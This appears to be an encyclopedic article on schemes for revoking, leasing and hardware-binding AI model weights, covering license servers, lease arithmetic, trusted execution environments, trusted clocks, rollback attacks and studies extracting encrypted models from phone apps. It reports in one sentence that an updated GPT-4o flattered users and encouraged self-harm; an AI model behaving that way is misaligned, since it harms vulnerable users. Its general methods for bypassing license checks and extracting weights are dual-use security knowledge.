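# Revocable, Expiring and Hardware-Bound Model Weights

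## What it would mean to recall a model

Revocable, expiring and hardware-bound model weights are proposed ways for a developer to keep some control over copies of an AI model after handing them over. A developer that publishes a model today can take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies people have already saved. The proposals range from encrypted files that need a key from the developer's server to models that open only inside one particular chip.

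### Weights, and what happens when someone runs them

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of them, in a file that can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to the newsletter essay *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. To run the model, a user needs only the weights, a powerful enough computer and the model's architecture, which is the order and layout of the arithmetic that uses the weights. In a process engineers call inference, the computer turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and converts the result into text or an image.

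According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, inference needs direct access to the value of every weight it uses. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but they are still too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, according to the white paper. This limits any lock on the weights, because a developer can encrypt the file in transit and on disk, but the weights must still appear somewhere in readable form (plaintext) when the model runs.

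A hosted model runs on a machine controlled by its developer or the developer's cloud provider. Users send prompts to the server and receive only the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places release options on a scale, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to weights that anyone may download. Once the weights are downloaded, the model can run on machines the developer does not control. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home.

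In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over three million downloads of that model a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

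Removing a model from Hugging Face or GitHub still limits access, because many casual users will not find another copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier for them, but motivated people can get the file from whoever has rehosted or stored it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

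### The powers a host has

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts. The developer can monitor use, limit the volume of requests, detect unusual patterns and investigate suspected misuse. It can also improve the safeguards, cut off a user or shut the model down. It loses all these powers over any downloaded copy. The table groups these powers and adds the filters that hosts commonly place around a model.

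| Power | What the host does with it | What remains after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and investigation | Spots suspicious use and traces it to an account | The developer sees neither prompts nor answers |
| Rate limits | Caps how much work one customer can get from the model | The recipient's own hardware sets the only cap |
| Filters around the model | Block harmful requests and answers | The recipient can switch them off |
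| Updates to safeguards | Reach every user at once | Reach only the users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal of access | Closes an account or retires the model | Existing copies go on running |

In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These steps depended on the requests passing through Anthropic's own systems.

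Safeguards trained into the weights do not solve this problem. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier Meta model, for under $200 of computing. If the recipient can remove a model's safeguards, the remaining options are to stop the copy from running or to stop the recipient from altering it. Proposals for locked weights therefore concentrate on the last row of the table.

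### Revocation, expiry and binding

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal is narrower and means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning finished products, but not the models inside them. Yet Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider of open weights could comply with a request to withdraw by ending the downloads, but it has no technical means of disabling copies that have already been downloaded.

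Three different aims hide in the everyday idea of taking a model back.

Revocation means ending a recipient's ability to use a copy of a model the developer has already delivered. A developer might want to stop use immediately after learning of a breach of contract or a dangerous capability it had missed. To do so, it needs either a channel to the copy or a copy that stops working unless its authorization is regularly renewed.

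With expiring weights, the recipient holds a lease, which is permission to use the model for a fixed time. When the lease runs out, the copy stops working unless the developer renews the lease. The developer does not have to find the copy or send it anything to disable it, but the scheme requires a clock that the recipient cannot turn back.

Binding restricts which devices can run a copy of the weights. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting models on phones and similar devices, fuses a private key into each chip at the factory and uses it to deliver the key that unlocks the weights. A copy of the encrypted file is useless on another device. Binding alone is not enough to recall a model, however, because the legitimate device can run its copy for as long as the hardware lasts.

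The aims also fail in different ways. If a hospital lost its internet connection for a month, a short lease would shut down its model even though it had done nothing wrong. If revocation instead depended on receiving a message, a dishonest user could keep a model running by disconnecting it. Most serious designs therefore combine the aims, for instance by binding a copy to approved machines and giving it a lease there.

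### Who wants a lock, and who does not

Developers want a way to recall a model to protect their property. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a customer with the plaintext weights could resell them or pass them on. A license can forbid this, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. It cites the allegation that military users adopted Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the license.

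Some customers also want such controls, because they could then run models that developers otherwise keep on their own servers. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest because it makes most of the chips involved, describes businesses that want to process sensitive data in an environment they control and depend less on metered access. Its reference design delivers the model encrypted to the customer's premises, so the developer never sees the customer's data. The design is also meant to prevent the customer from seeing the weights.

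Governments' interest in recalling models comes from concern about misuse. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical troubleshooting in dangerous biology, and that other leading open models scored about the same. Zhang writes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognized withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it. A working lock on the weights would give governments an option between publishing and withholding them. Others look to trade law, including Khawam (2026), who argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

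As users of AI, governments may want models that cannot be recalled. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a state needs weights that no vendor can withdraw and that it can adapt on classified data in an air-gapped environment, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. For such a state, a developer's power to revoke a model is a supply-chain risk. Commercial users have faced a milder version of this risk. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in 2026, every application built on them had to migrate or stop working, while organizations running open weights on their own machines faced no such deadline.

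These motives set different standards for success. A developer worried about lost sales can tolerate a few pirated copies as long as most customers keep paying, but for a government worried about a biological weapon, a single unlocked copy in the wrong hands may mean the recall has failed.

### The recipient owns the machine

A threat model states who might attack a system and what they can do. The threat model for locked weights is severe because the recipient, meaning whoever holds the copy, controls the machine it runs on. They can read the disk and the ordinary memory, replace the operating system, pause a program halfway, set the clock, unplug the network cable and open the case. They can do this in private and as often as they like, and they need to succeed only once, because plaintext weights saved to a disk are an ordinary file that works on any suitable computer without a license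 check.

Securing a model is usually easier in the cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the service provider whose machines do the computing. A large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff stole a model. When the developer ships the model to a customer's own site, the customer takes over the service provider's role, so the party with a reason to extract the weights also has physical access to the hardware.

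How much this matters depends on who the recipient is, and four cases will recur.

An honest recipient keeps to the agreement, so the lock adds no protection against them beyond what the contract already provides, but it does inconvenience them.

A careless holder means no harm but leaves the weights on a shared drive, in an old backup or on a laptop that goes missing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that insecure backups can compromise a model's confidentiality however well the inference system works. Ordinary encryption of stored files removes much of this risk.

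The determined individual has skill, patience and perhaps a few thousand dollars for equipment. They may not invent anything themselves, because a published method is enough.

A state has laboratories, specialized staff and years to work. RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for model weights. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable nations. For those levels, RAND asks for hardware protected against physical attack, encryption keys that the hardware generates and keeps, and audited, signed code that does not leak the weights.

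Zhang proposes finer distinctions, by technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. These attributes help explain the wide gap between the last two cases, since a gifted individual may match a state's engineers in sophistication but lack their organization and infrastructure. There is little direct experience to draw on, however. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025.

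A determined person who unlocks a model can post the unlocked copy online, where careless and unskilled people can get it too. A locked model that anyone may download therefore has to withstand the most capable person who wants to unlock it. A developer that delivers only to ten vetted hospitals has to worry about those hospitals and anyone able to break into them.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

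Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, in practice a long random number, can restore it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and it is fast, which suits a file of several hundred gigabytes. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Designers usually combine the two methods. In *Tessera*, the developer encrypts the weights with AES, a standard symmetric method, using a random 256-bit key for each model. The developer then delivers that short key using RSA, a standard public-key method, and the device's own pair of keys. A 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, far too many to guess, so attackers look for a copy of the key or for the weights after decryption.

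A hash is a short number of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good modern method, nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature links a hash to a person or a device. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check that this signer approved exactly this file. A signature lets a recipient check that a model's weights are genuine, but it doesn't hide them or stop a thief from running the model.

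None of this protects weights while a processor is using them. Designers do that with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory or blocks access to it, shuts out the operating system and disables the debugging tools that programmers normally use to look inside. Running whole workloads this way is called confidential computing. Cohere, which sells language models, explains in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that modern server processors can place an entire virtual machine, a complete simulated computer, inside a TEE. An AI model's weights also pass through the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), which needs its own protection.

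The developer, far away, has to know that a TEE is really there before sending it a key. Attestation supplies the evidence, in roughly these steps:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware takes a hash of each layer of software, from the boot code up to the program that will run the model. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The hardware signs the measurements with a private key that it holds. The signed statement is the attestation.
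3. A license server, which some sources call a key broker, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones the developer has approved.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the decryption key to the TEE, and the weights become plaintext only inside the protected memory.

A model delivered in this form is a sealed model. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) describes a TEE as hardware that stops even the machine's owner from observing the computation, but vendors promise less. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an administrator who tries to read the memory or take unencrypted weights off the disk. It excludes physical attacks, flaws in the inference program, and side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing or power use, that reveal a secret. An owner with physical access and plenty of time is well placed to try physical attacks and exploit side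 channels.

Attestation also depends on the signing key in the hardware staying secret, a condition Pattern Labs and Anthropic state explicitly. An attacker who extracted that key could forge an attestation from a machine with no protection. The license server would receive a valid signature and the approved measurements, and would send the machine the key to the weights.

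## Encrypted weights, license servers and expiry dates

Software vendors have long used license servers to control copies on customers' machines, and the same arrangement can work for model weights without special hardware. The developer encrypts the weights, lets anyone have the encrypted file, and keeps the key on a server that releases it only to customers with a valid license.

### One file, many wrapped keys

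The basic protocol has five steps.

1. The developer generates a random model key and encrypts the weights with it once. Every customer receives the same file.
2. For each customer, the developer encrypts the model key under another key that belongs to that customer. Engineers call this wrapping. A thousand customers need a thousand wrapped keys, each well under a kilobyte, but only one file of several hundred gigabytes.
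3. When the customer starts the model, the loading software sends the license server some proof of identity, such as a signature made with the customer's private key.
4. The server looks up the account, checks that the license is still valid, and sends the wrapped key.
5. The software unwraps the model key, decrypts the weights into memory and runs the model.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a version of this protocol to Safetensors, a popular file format for published models. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights). Loading software uses the header to fetch only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would prevent this selective loading, so CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and signs it to expose tampering. It encrypts each tensor with its own random key, then encrypts those keys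 with a master key.

The header also carries the wrapped tensor keys, the address of the license server and two sets of rules. The loading software checks one set on the user's machine, for example whether the software environment is acceptable. The server applies the other set before it releases the master key. The developer can post the file on a public model-sharing site, since nobody can use the encrypted weights without the master key.

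Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete file but none of the keys. They also assume that the license server is trustworthy, and do not address how to protect it. That is a large assumption, because an intruder who stole the server's master keys could decrypt every copy of every model it protects.

The protocol also depends on how the server recognizes a customer. TotalView, a debugger, uses a commercial license server that can hold a list of allowed or blocked users. According to TotalView's *Managing License Access with Model Definitions*, these lists contain usernames instead of machine identifiers. A customer can lend a username to someone else, or copy a private key stored in an ordinary file. *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, a 2026 proposal for running AI on local devices, uses stronger identification. Its server checks an attestation, then wraps the model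 key so that only the TEE of one particular device can unwrap it.

### Two shipped systems

Since 2020, Apple has let developers encrypt their models in Core ML, its framework for running models inside apps. Two Apple engineers demonstrate the process in Katti and Durant (2020), *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's server generates the key, stores it and sends back a copy, which Xcode uses to encrypt the model. The first time an app loads the model on a user's device, the operating system fetches the key and stores it securely. The file on disk stays encrypted, and the decrypted model exists only in memory.

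Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, examined the key request and found a key ID, the model's name and the developer's team ID. These identify the product and its developer, but not a customer whose license might lapse. Katti and Durant say a device never needs to fetch the same key twice. Core ML encryption therefore makes a model harder to copy out of an app, but it does not give the developer a way to end a customer's access. If Apple stopped supplying a key, new devices could not open the model, but devices that had already stored the key should still be able to.

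Apple still documents this feature, but in 2026 it introduced a separate framework for neural networks. The overview in *Core AI* lists topics such as inference, caching and debugging, but not encryption. It directs developers to Core ML for other kinds of model, such as decision trees.

Intel's OpenVINO Security Add-on came closer to a full license system. OpenVINO is Intel's toolkit for running models on its processors, and the add-on let a model's developer sell access to individual customers. The OpenVINO guide illustrates a sale with a small face-detection model. The developer encrypts the model and creates a master license. The customer sends a certificate, which contains a public key and identifies its owner, and says how long they need the model. The developer sets a time limit, which is 30 days in this example. They then combine the master license, the time limit, the certificate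 and a signed description of the approved software into a customer license, and register it with the license server.

The customer receives two files, the encrypted model and the license. Each time the customer's software loads the model, it contacts the license server to check that the license is valid. A license can also limit how many times the customer runs the model. The customer needs an internet connection to the server and a machine with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and records which software started.

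Intel has since stopped developing the product, according to an Intel notice shown on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The index lists the code as archived and last changed in October 2024. OpenVINO itself does not encrypt models, and its security guidance suggests third-party tools for developers who want encryption.

### Refusing the next key

To revoke a copy, the developer blocks the customer's account, and the server refuses the next request for a key. The encrypted file stays on the customer's disk, so if the customer settles the dispute or pays the bill, the developer can unblock the account and the file works again without another download.

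A revocation takes effect when the software next checks with the license server. In the OpenVINO guide, this check happens when the model loads, so a customer's server that runs for months without restarting could keep using a revoked model all that time. To avoid this, a developer can have the software renew its permission while the model is running and shut the model down if a renewal fails.

When a license server denies a customer's request, the old key still opens the encrypted weights file the customer already has. The developer could encrypt the next version of the model under a new key and withhold that key from the blocked customer, but this would not lock the old file. Revocation therefore works only if the customer's software discards the model key when permission ends. A customer who has already copied the decrypted weights out of memory no longer needs the key.

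### How long a lease should last

A lease limits the delay. Suppose each lease lasts L hours and the software renews it every R hours, where R is less than L. Each successful renewal starts a new L-hour lease.

A copy can keep running for almost L hours if the developer revokes it just after a renewal, and for about L − R hours if the developer revokes it just before the next one. For revocations at random times, the average is the midpoint, L − R/2 hours.

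The same calculation applies to an honest customer who loses the connection. The worst time for an outage to begin is just before a renewal, when only L − R hours remain on the lease, so L − R is the longest outage the customer can be sure to survive. A longer outage might do no harm if it began sooner after a renewal.

With L = 24 and R = 12, a revoked copy can run for up to 24 hours, but an honest customer's copy is only guaranteed to keep running through a 12-hour outage. A copy that renews at noon has permission until noon the next day. If the developer revokes it at 12:05 p.m., it can run for another 23 hours and 55 minutes. If an honest customer's connection instead fails at 11:55 p.m., just before the midnight renewal, the model stops at noon, 12 hours and 5 minutes later, unless the connection returns.

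The table applies the formulas to several choices. The last column shows how many renewals the server would handle each day for 10,000 copies.

| Lease (L) | Renewal interval (R) | Longest run after revocation | Outage an honest user is sure to survive | Renewals a day for 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 480,000 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 20,000 |
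| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days | 10,000 |
| 31 days | 1 day | 31 days | 30 days | 10,000 |

Renewing a lease more often helps honest customers without increasing the maximum delay after revocation. If the 24-hour lease renewed every hour, they could count on working through a 23-hour outage. But even very frequent renewal cannot remove the conflict between quick revocation and offline use. To guarantee that a customer can work offline for a time T, the developer needs a lease of at least T + R, where R is the renewal interval, and a revoked copy can run for that long too. If a hospital must be able to work for a month without a connection, the lease it needs would also let a dishonest customer use the model for more than a month after revocation.

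The developer can ease the conflict by giving customers leases of different lengths, for instance 31 days for a vetted hospital and 24 hours for a new account. It can also send a shutdown message as soon as it revokes a copy, but a dishonest customer can block the message and keep using the copy until the lease expires.

### Expiry without a network

Some customers use machines that never connect to a network, such as those in an air-gapped laboratory. For these machines, the developer could issue a signed license with an expiry date and have the software compare that date with the computer's clock. The signature prevents the customer from changing the expiry date, but the customer could still set the clock back so that the computer accepts an expired license.

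Moving the software into a TEE does not automatically solve this. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) notes that TEEs do not protect the time supplied by the operating system. The processor has its own time-stamp counter, which rises at a fixed rate on recent Intel chips, but *TriHaRd* (2025) explains that the operating system can change the counter's value. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can also shift or rescale the time each virtual machine reads.

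The software needs a trusted time source, one that the recipient cannot set. This is fairly easy with a network connection. The software sends a fresh random number to a time server, which signs the number together with the current time. The random number prevents the recipient from passing off an old reply as new. The recipient can still delay a genuine reply, so the software must also limit how long it waits.

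Fernandez and colleagues use a group of clock servers running inside TEEs. If the operating system interrupts a server, its measure of elapsed time is no longer reliable. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) describes how the server then requests the time from another member of the group or, failing that, from an outside time authority. An isolated customer cannot reach the outside authority and may own every machine in the group.

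T3E, another design that the same analysis discusses, instead takes the time from a TPM inside the machine. Since the operating system could hold back the TPM's messages, T3E lets the software use each timestamp only a limited number of times, then stalls it until a new one arrives. The right limit depends on the program, the workload and the hardware. If the limit is too low, an honest user's model will stall needlessly, but raising it lets an attacker delay the clock for longer.

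Some phone and embedded processors have a secure timer that the ordinary operating system cannot access. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, reports that TEEs based on Arm's TrustZone can use such a timer, but that researchers regularly find flaws in their software. An attacker who exploits one of these flaws may also take control of the clock.

Enforcing a calendar date offline requires a clock that keeps running on its own power and that the owner cannot reset. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a clock for small devices that counts ticks since the last restart, and notes that the most privileged firmware can set it. Even if nobody tampers with such a clock, it cannot show how long the device was off.

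A developer could sell a fixed amount of use, such as 1,000 answers or 200 hours of running time, instead of setting an expiry date. The same 2026 design includes a function that measures how long a program has spent running inside its TEE. The software would need somewhere safe to record how much the customer had used.

### Restoring an old saved state

Suppose a license allows 1,000 answers, and the software keeps an encrypted, signed record of the number used. A customer copies the disk after using 10 answers, uses the other 990, and then restores the copy. The software now finds a genuine record of only 10 answers used, so it allows another 990. Encryption and signatures do not prevent this, because the customer has not forged anything. Security researchers call this a rollback attack, which *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes as replacing stored data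 with an older version that is also authentic.

An online license server avoids this problem by keeping the record on the developer's side. Offline, the usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that software can increase but never decrease or reset. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains that software increases the counter each time it saves its state and stores the new value with the state as a version number. If the counter is at 1,000 and the restored record is numbered 10, the software can detect that the record is old and refuse to run.

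The counter can also protect a record of the latest time the software has read from the clock, so the customer cannot turn the clock back past that point. They can still slow the clock, because the counter records the order of events but not the time between them. If they set the clock to one minute past the last recorded time at the start of every session, a 30-day license might last for years.

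Hardware counters are slow and wear out. *CRISP* (2024), which describes a storage system designed to resist rollback, lists a limit of 1.05 million increments for the counters in SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, and response times of 60 to 250 milliseconds. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) measured about 13 increments a second. A counter would reach its limit in less than a day at that rate, but would last more than a century if the software incremented it once an hour. A developer can use this hardware to meter use by the hour, but may struggle to meter every answer on a busy machine.

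ROTE, published in 2017, replaces the hardware counter with a group of machines. Each machine holds the latest counter value in memory, so if the owner restores an old state on one, the others still have the newer value. *CRISP* gives response times of roughly 1 to 15 milliseconds for a group of four ROTE servers, with no limit on the number of increments. However, *Trust Management as a Service* reports that ROTE's protection is considered less robust than that of hardware counters. ROTE is better suited to a cloud with several independent operators than to a customer who owns all four machines and can switch them off together.

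*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a system that also works without a hardware counter. It ran between 96 and 2,063 times faster than a system that waited for a counter at every step, though the hardware counter had the advantage of detecting an attack immediately. The paper also covers forking, in which the owner starts two copies from the same saved state. With a metered license, forking could let the owner use the same allowance twice.

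PALÆMON, the system in *Trust Management as a Service*, combines the two approaches. Programs send a short summary of their files to a central service each time they save, and a single hardware counter protects the service. In its strict mode, an attacker can roll back the programs only by rolling back that counter. A developer could adapt this for a customer with many machines by having one protected service on site keep the usage records for all of them.

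Rollback protection can also block honest users. Restoring a backup after a disk failure produces the same counter mismatch as restoring an old copy to cheat. Moving to a new computer causes a similar problem, because the saved state moves but the old machine's counter does not. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* handles this by transferring the counter value along with the state and stopping the program if the new machine does not load it correctly. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) treats rollback as something cloud customers sometimes need, and accepts it if it is secure and leaves a record others can audit.

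### When the server goes away

A license server can fail even if the developer never intends to revoke anything. In July 2025 several app makers found that Apple's key server no longer recognized the keys for their Core ML models. In the developer forum thread *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, one developer reported that the failure began without a code change. Another said that all of their team's users had the error and that the models loaded again the next day. The second developer suspected a temporary fault at Apple, but nobody in the thread confirmed this or explained why the fault affected all users, since devices that had stored the key should not have needed the server.

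Apple's sample code for the feature, in *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*, treats a failure to fetch the key as a network problem. A broken connection, a server fault and a deliberate refusal can all look the same to the user. If the software keeps running when the server doesn't answer, anyone can evade revocation by disconnecting from the network. Making it stop instead makes revocation harder to evade, but a server fault then causes an outage for every customer whose lease expires during it.

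If a license server shuts down permanently, copies on a lease stop within L hours of their last renewal and do not recover. Under a design like Core ML's, devices that already hold the key can continue, but a customer who replaces a broken device may be unable to open the model on the new one. When Intel abandoned the Security Add-on, that alone did not cut anyone off, because each software vendor ran its own license server. A vendor's bankruptcy would be worse for its customers. In the OpenVINO guide, the license contains the server's address, so a successor company would have to keep the old address working or issue new licenses. In *CryptoTensors*, the address is in the signed header, so changing it requires the developer's signing key.

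Customers can negotiate some protection in advance. A license server on the customer's own site removes the dependence on the internet but gives the customer physical access to the server. Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds the key and releases it under agreed conditions, such as the developer's bankruptcy. The customer then depends on the escrow company staying in business, and the escrow company could also leak the key.

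A developer that closes down could also publish the model key. Every customer could then keep using the model, but anyone else with a copy of the encrypted file could use it too, including people whose access the developer had revoked. A company that locked the weights mainly to protect its sales might accept this once it had stopped selling, but one that feared misuse could not safely promise to publish the key.

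## Why control ends once weights are decrypted on the user's machine

A developer controls a locked model only while the recipient still needs something from the developer, such as a key or a renewed lease. A recipient who saves a decrypted copy of the weights no longer needs anything from the developer. Ordinary encryption and license servers cannot stop recipients from saving such a copy on a machine they own.

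1. To run a model, a computer needs the weights in memory as usable numbers.
2. Whoever controls a computer can read its memory.
3. A license check in ordinary software is an instruction that the computer's owner can remove.
4. A plaintext copy of the weights runs without a key, a license server or a clock.
5. Every copy of that copy is perfect, so one leak can supply everyone.

The argument applies only to recipients who have been able to run the model at least once. Someone who downloads the encrypted file but never gets a key has no decrypted weights to find in memory. Encryption therefore works well against outsiders, but less well against customers, who need a key to run the model.

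### Usable numbers in readable memory

Thieves who target models on phones and other small devices assume that the plaintext will reach memory eventually, however many times the developer has encrypted it. This is how *SoK*, a 2024 survey of model theft by Nayan and colleagues, describes their approach. (Several security surveys share that title, which is short for "systematization of knowledge".)

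Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that a large server copies the plaintext weights into the GPU's memory when it starts and leaves them there. The GPU reads them on every pass through the model and never changes them, so a service that runs for a month exposes the same weights for a month.

A developer could instead write software that decrypts one layer at a time and erases it after use. Each layer would then be in memory only briefly, but a language model uses every layer to produce each word or part of a word, so the machine's owner could copy the layers from memory one by one. With models that use only part of each layer at a time, the owner would need to run more prompts to collect everything. Decrypting hundreds of gigabytes again and again would also make the model very slow.

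Computing on encrypted weights would remove the need to decrypt them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic found that the methods are still too immature for AI inference at scale.

Reading memory is easy on a PC or a server, where the owner is also the administrator. Phone makers restrict what owners can do, but *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting language models on phones, notes that phones are prone to jailbreaking, which removes those restrictions. *FlexServe* (2026) points out that the kernel, the core of a phone's operating system, is large and prone to bugs, and that an attacker who compromises it can also steal the weights during inference.

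Keeping the plaintext off the disk does not prevent the model from being copied. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) considers apps that store only an encrypted model and apps that download the model each time they need it. In both cases, someone with privileged access to the device can capture the model as the inference software loads it.

Trusted execution environments are designed to stop whoever controls a computer from reading its memory. However, Jain and colleagues warn that current NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing restrict access to their memory but do not encrypt it, so someone who physically probes the hardware could still recover the plaintext.

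CloakLM, a software-only defense by Jain and colleagues, shuffles the weights around the GPU's memory so that an outsider who captures the raw contents gets a jumble. The inference software must still be able to locate every weight, so the method does not protect against anyone who controls the host computer, including a customer who runs the model on their own machine. They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

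### Removing the check

A license check determines whether the model runs. If the check is part of an ordinary program, the machine's owner can change the program so that it always runs the model. The developer can sign the program to reveal such changes, but the signature only helps if something the owner doesn't control verifies it.

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two colleagues, all at Microsoft, wrote that tying a program to one computer requires both a machine identity that the computer's owner cannot fake and checking code that the owner cannot easily alter. They considered this easier than protecting a film or a song, which also requires the protection system to hide a secret. Weights are like the film in this respect, because an owner who has copied them out of memory can load them into a different program without altering the one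 that contains the check.

The customer cannot edit a check that runs on the developer's server, and attestation lets the server verify the software on the customer's machine as well. Trusted hardware is therefore meant to protect both the memory and the license check.

Some licenses are easy to copy without altering any software. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that app developers often shipped a supplier's license file unprotected inside their apps. In 60 cases, apps from different companies shared a license, and one license turned up in apps from 12 companies. The researchers thought this pointed to illegal use.

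Even a plaintext copy may need some work before it runs, because the user has to know the model's architecture and input format. Sun and colleagues studied a malware detector whose developer had left the model in plaintext but encrypted the list of more than a thousand input features, and they recovered that list too. But more than 81% of the apps in their study contained models that someone could use directly.

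Key-dependent models have weights altered to give poor answers without a secret, which is meant to make the plaintext weights insufficient on their own. However, a digital copy works as well as the original, whatever lock is used. A hidden fingerprint may help the developer trace a leaked copy, but it does not stop anyone from running that copy.

### What researchers recovered from phone apps

Researchers can measure how well locked models resist extraction by downloading and inspecting thousands of phone apps. In an early study published in 2019, Xu and colleagues extracted 211 models from apps on Google Play. Nayan and colleagues report that only 19.2% of the models were encrypted.

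Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 602 of these (41%), the models were not encrypted. The researchers identified encrypted files by checking whether their contents looked random, as well-encrypted data does.

The researchers then tested whether encryption kept the models secret once the apps were running. They ran 82 apps on their own phones while searching the memory with widely available tools. Many of the apps never used a model, for example because a loan app required a local bank account. The machine-learning feature ran in 29 apps, and the researchers recovered models from 18 of them (62%, though the paper gives 66%). Many apps used the same models from the same suppliers, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps.

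The researchers favored popular models when choosing from the Chinese stores, so the 82 apps were not a random sample and the 62% cannot be generalized to all encrypted models. The result is still worrying because they deliberately used a simple attack. They attributed the 11 failures to limits in their tool.

The developer of one online lending app encrypted each model, bundled the encrypted files and encrypted the bundle, but the plaintext models still appeared in memory. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose apps had leaked models, and five replied. One said it was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely.

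Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, repeated the exercise with newer apps. They wanted to add ownership marks to models already inside apps, so they first had to extract them. They collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in TensorFlow Lite, a Google format for phones. These apps contained 1,345 plaintext models and only 21 encrypted ones.

Sun and colleagues' method recovered 7 of the 21 encrypted models. Huang and colleagues recovered 19 with an improved version that filled in missing descriptions of the models' inputs and outputs. Twenty-one models are too few for a precise success rate, but the comparison shows that an attack can improve even when the encryption doesn't change. Huang and colleagues call the theft of models from devices "theoretically unsolvable" without system-level protection such as a TEE.

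| | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Apps collected | 46,753 | 63,121 |
| Apps with models that the study identified | 1,468 | 403 (TensorFlow Lite only) |
| Encryption | None in 41% of these apps | 21 of 1,366 models encrypted |
| Encrypted models recovered | From 18 of the 29 apps that ran their models | 19 of 21 |

Attacks are less certain to succeed outside the researchers' own tests. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* and found that attacks developed on a test bench often fail against real apps. When Nayan and colleagues tried published attacks and defenses on real models, some performed worse than reported, and they could not reproduce others. Yet Tsiatsikas and colleagues also cover DeMistify, a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or about 83%.

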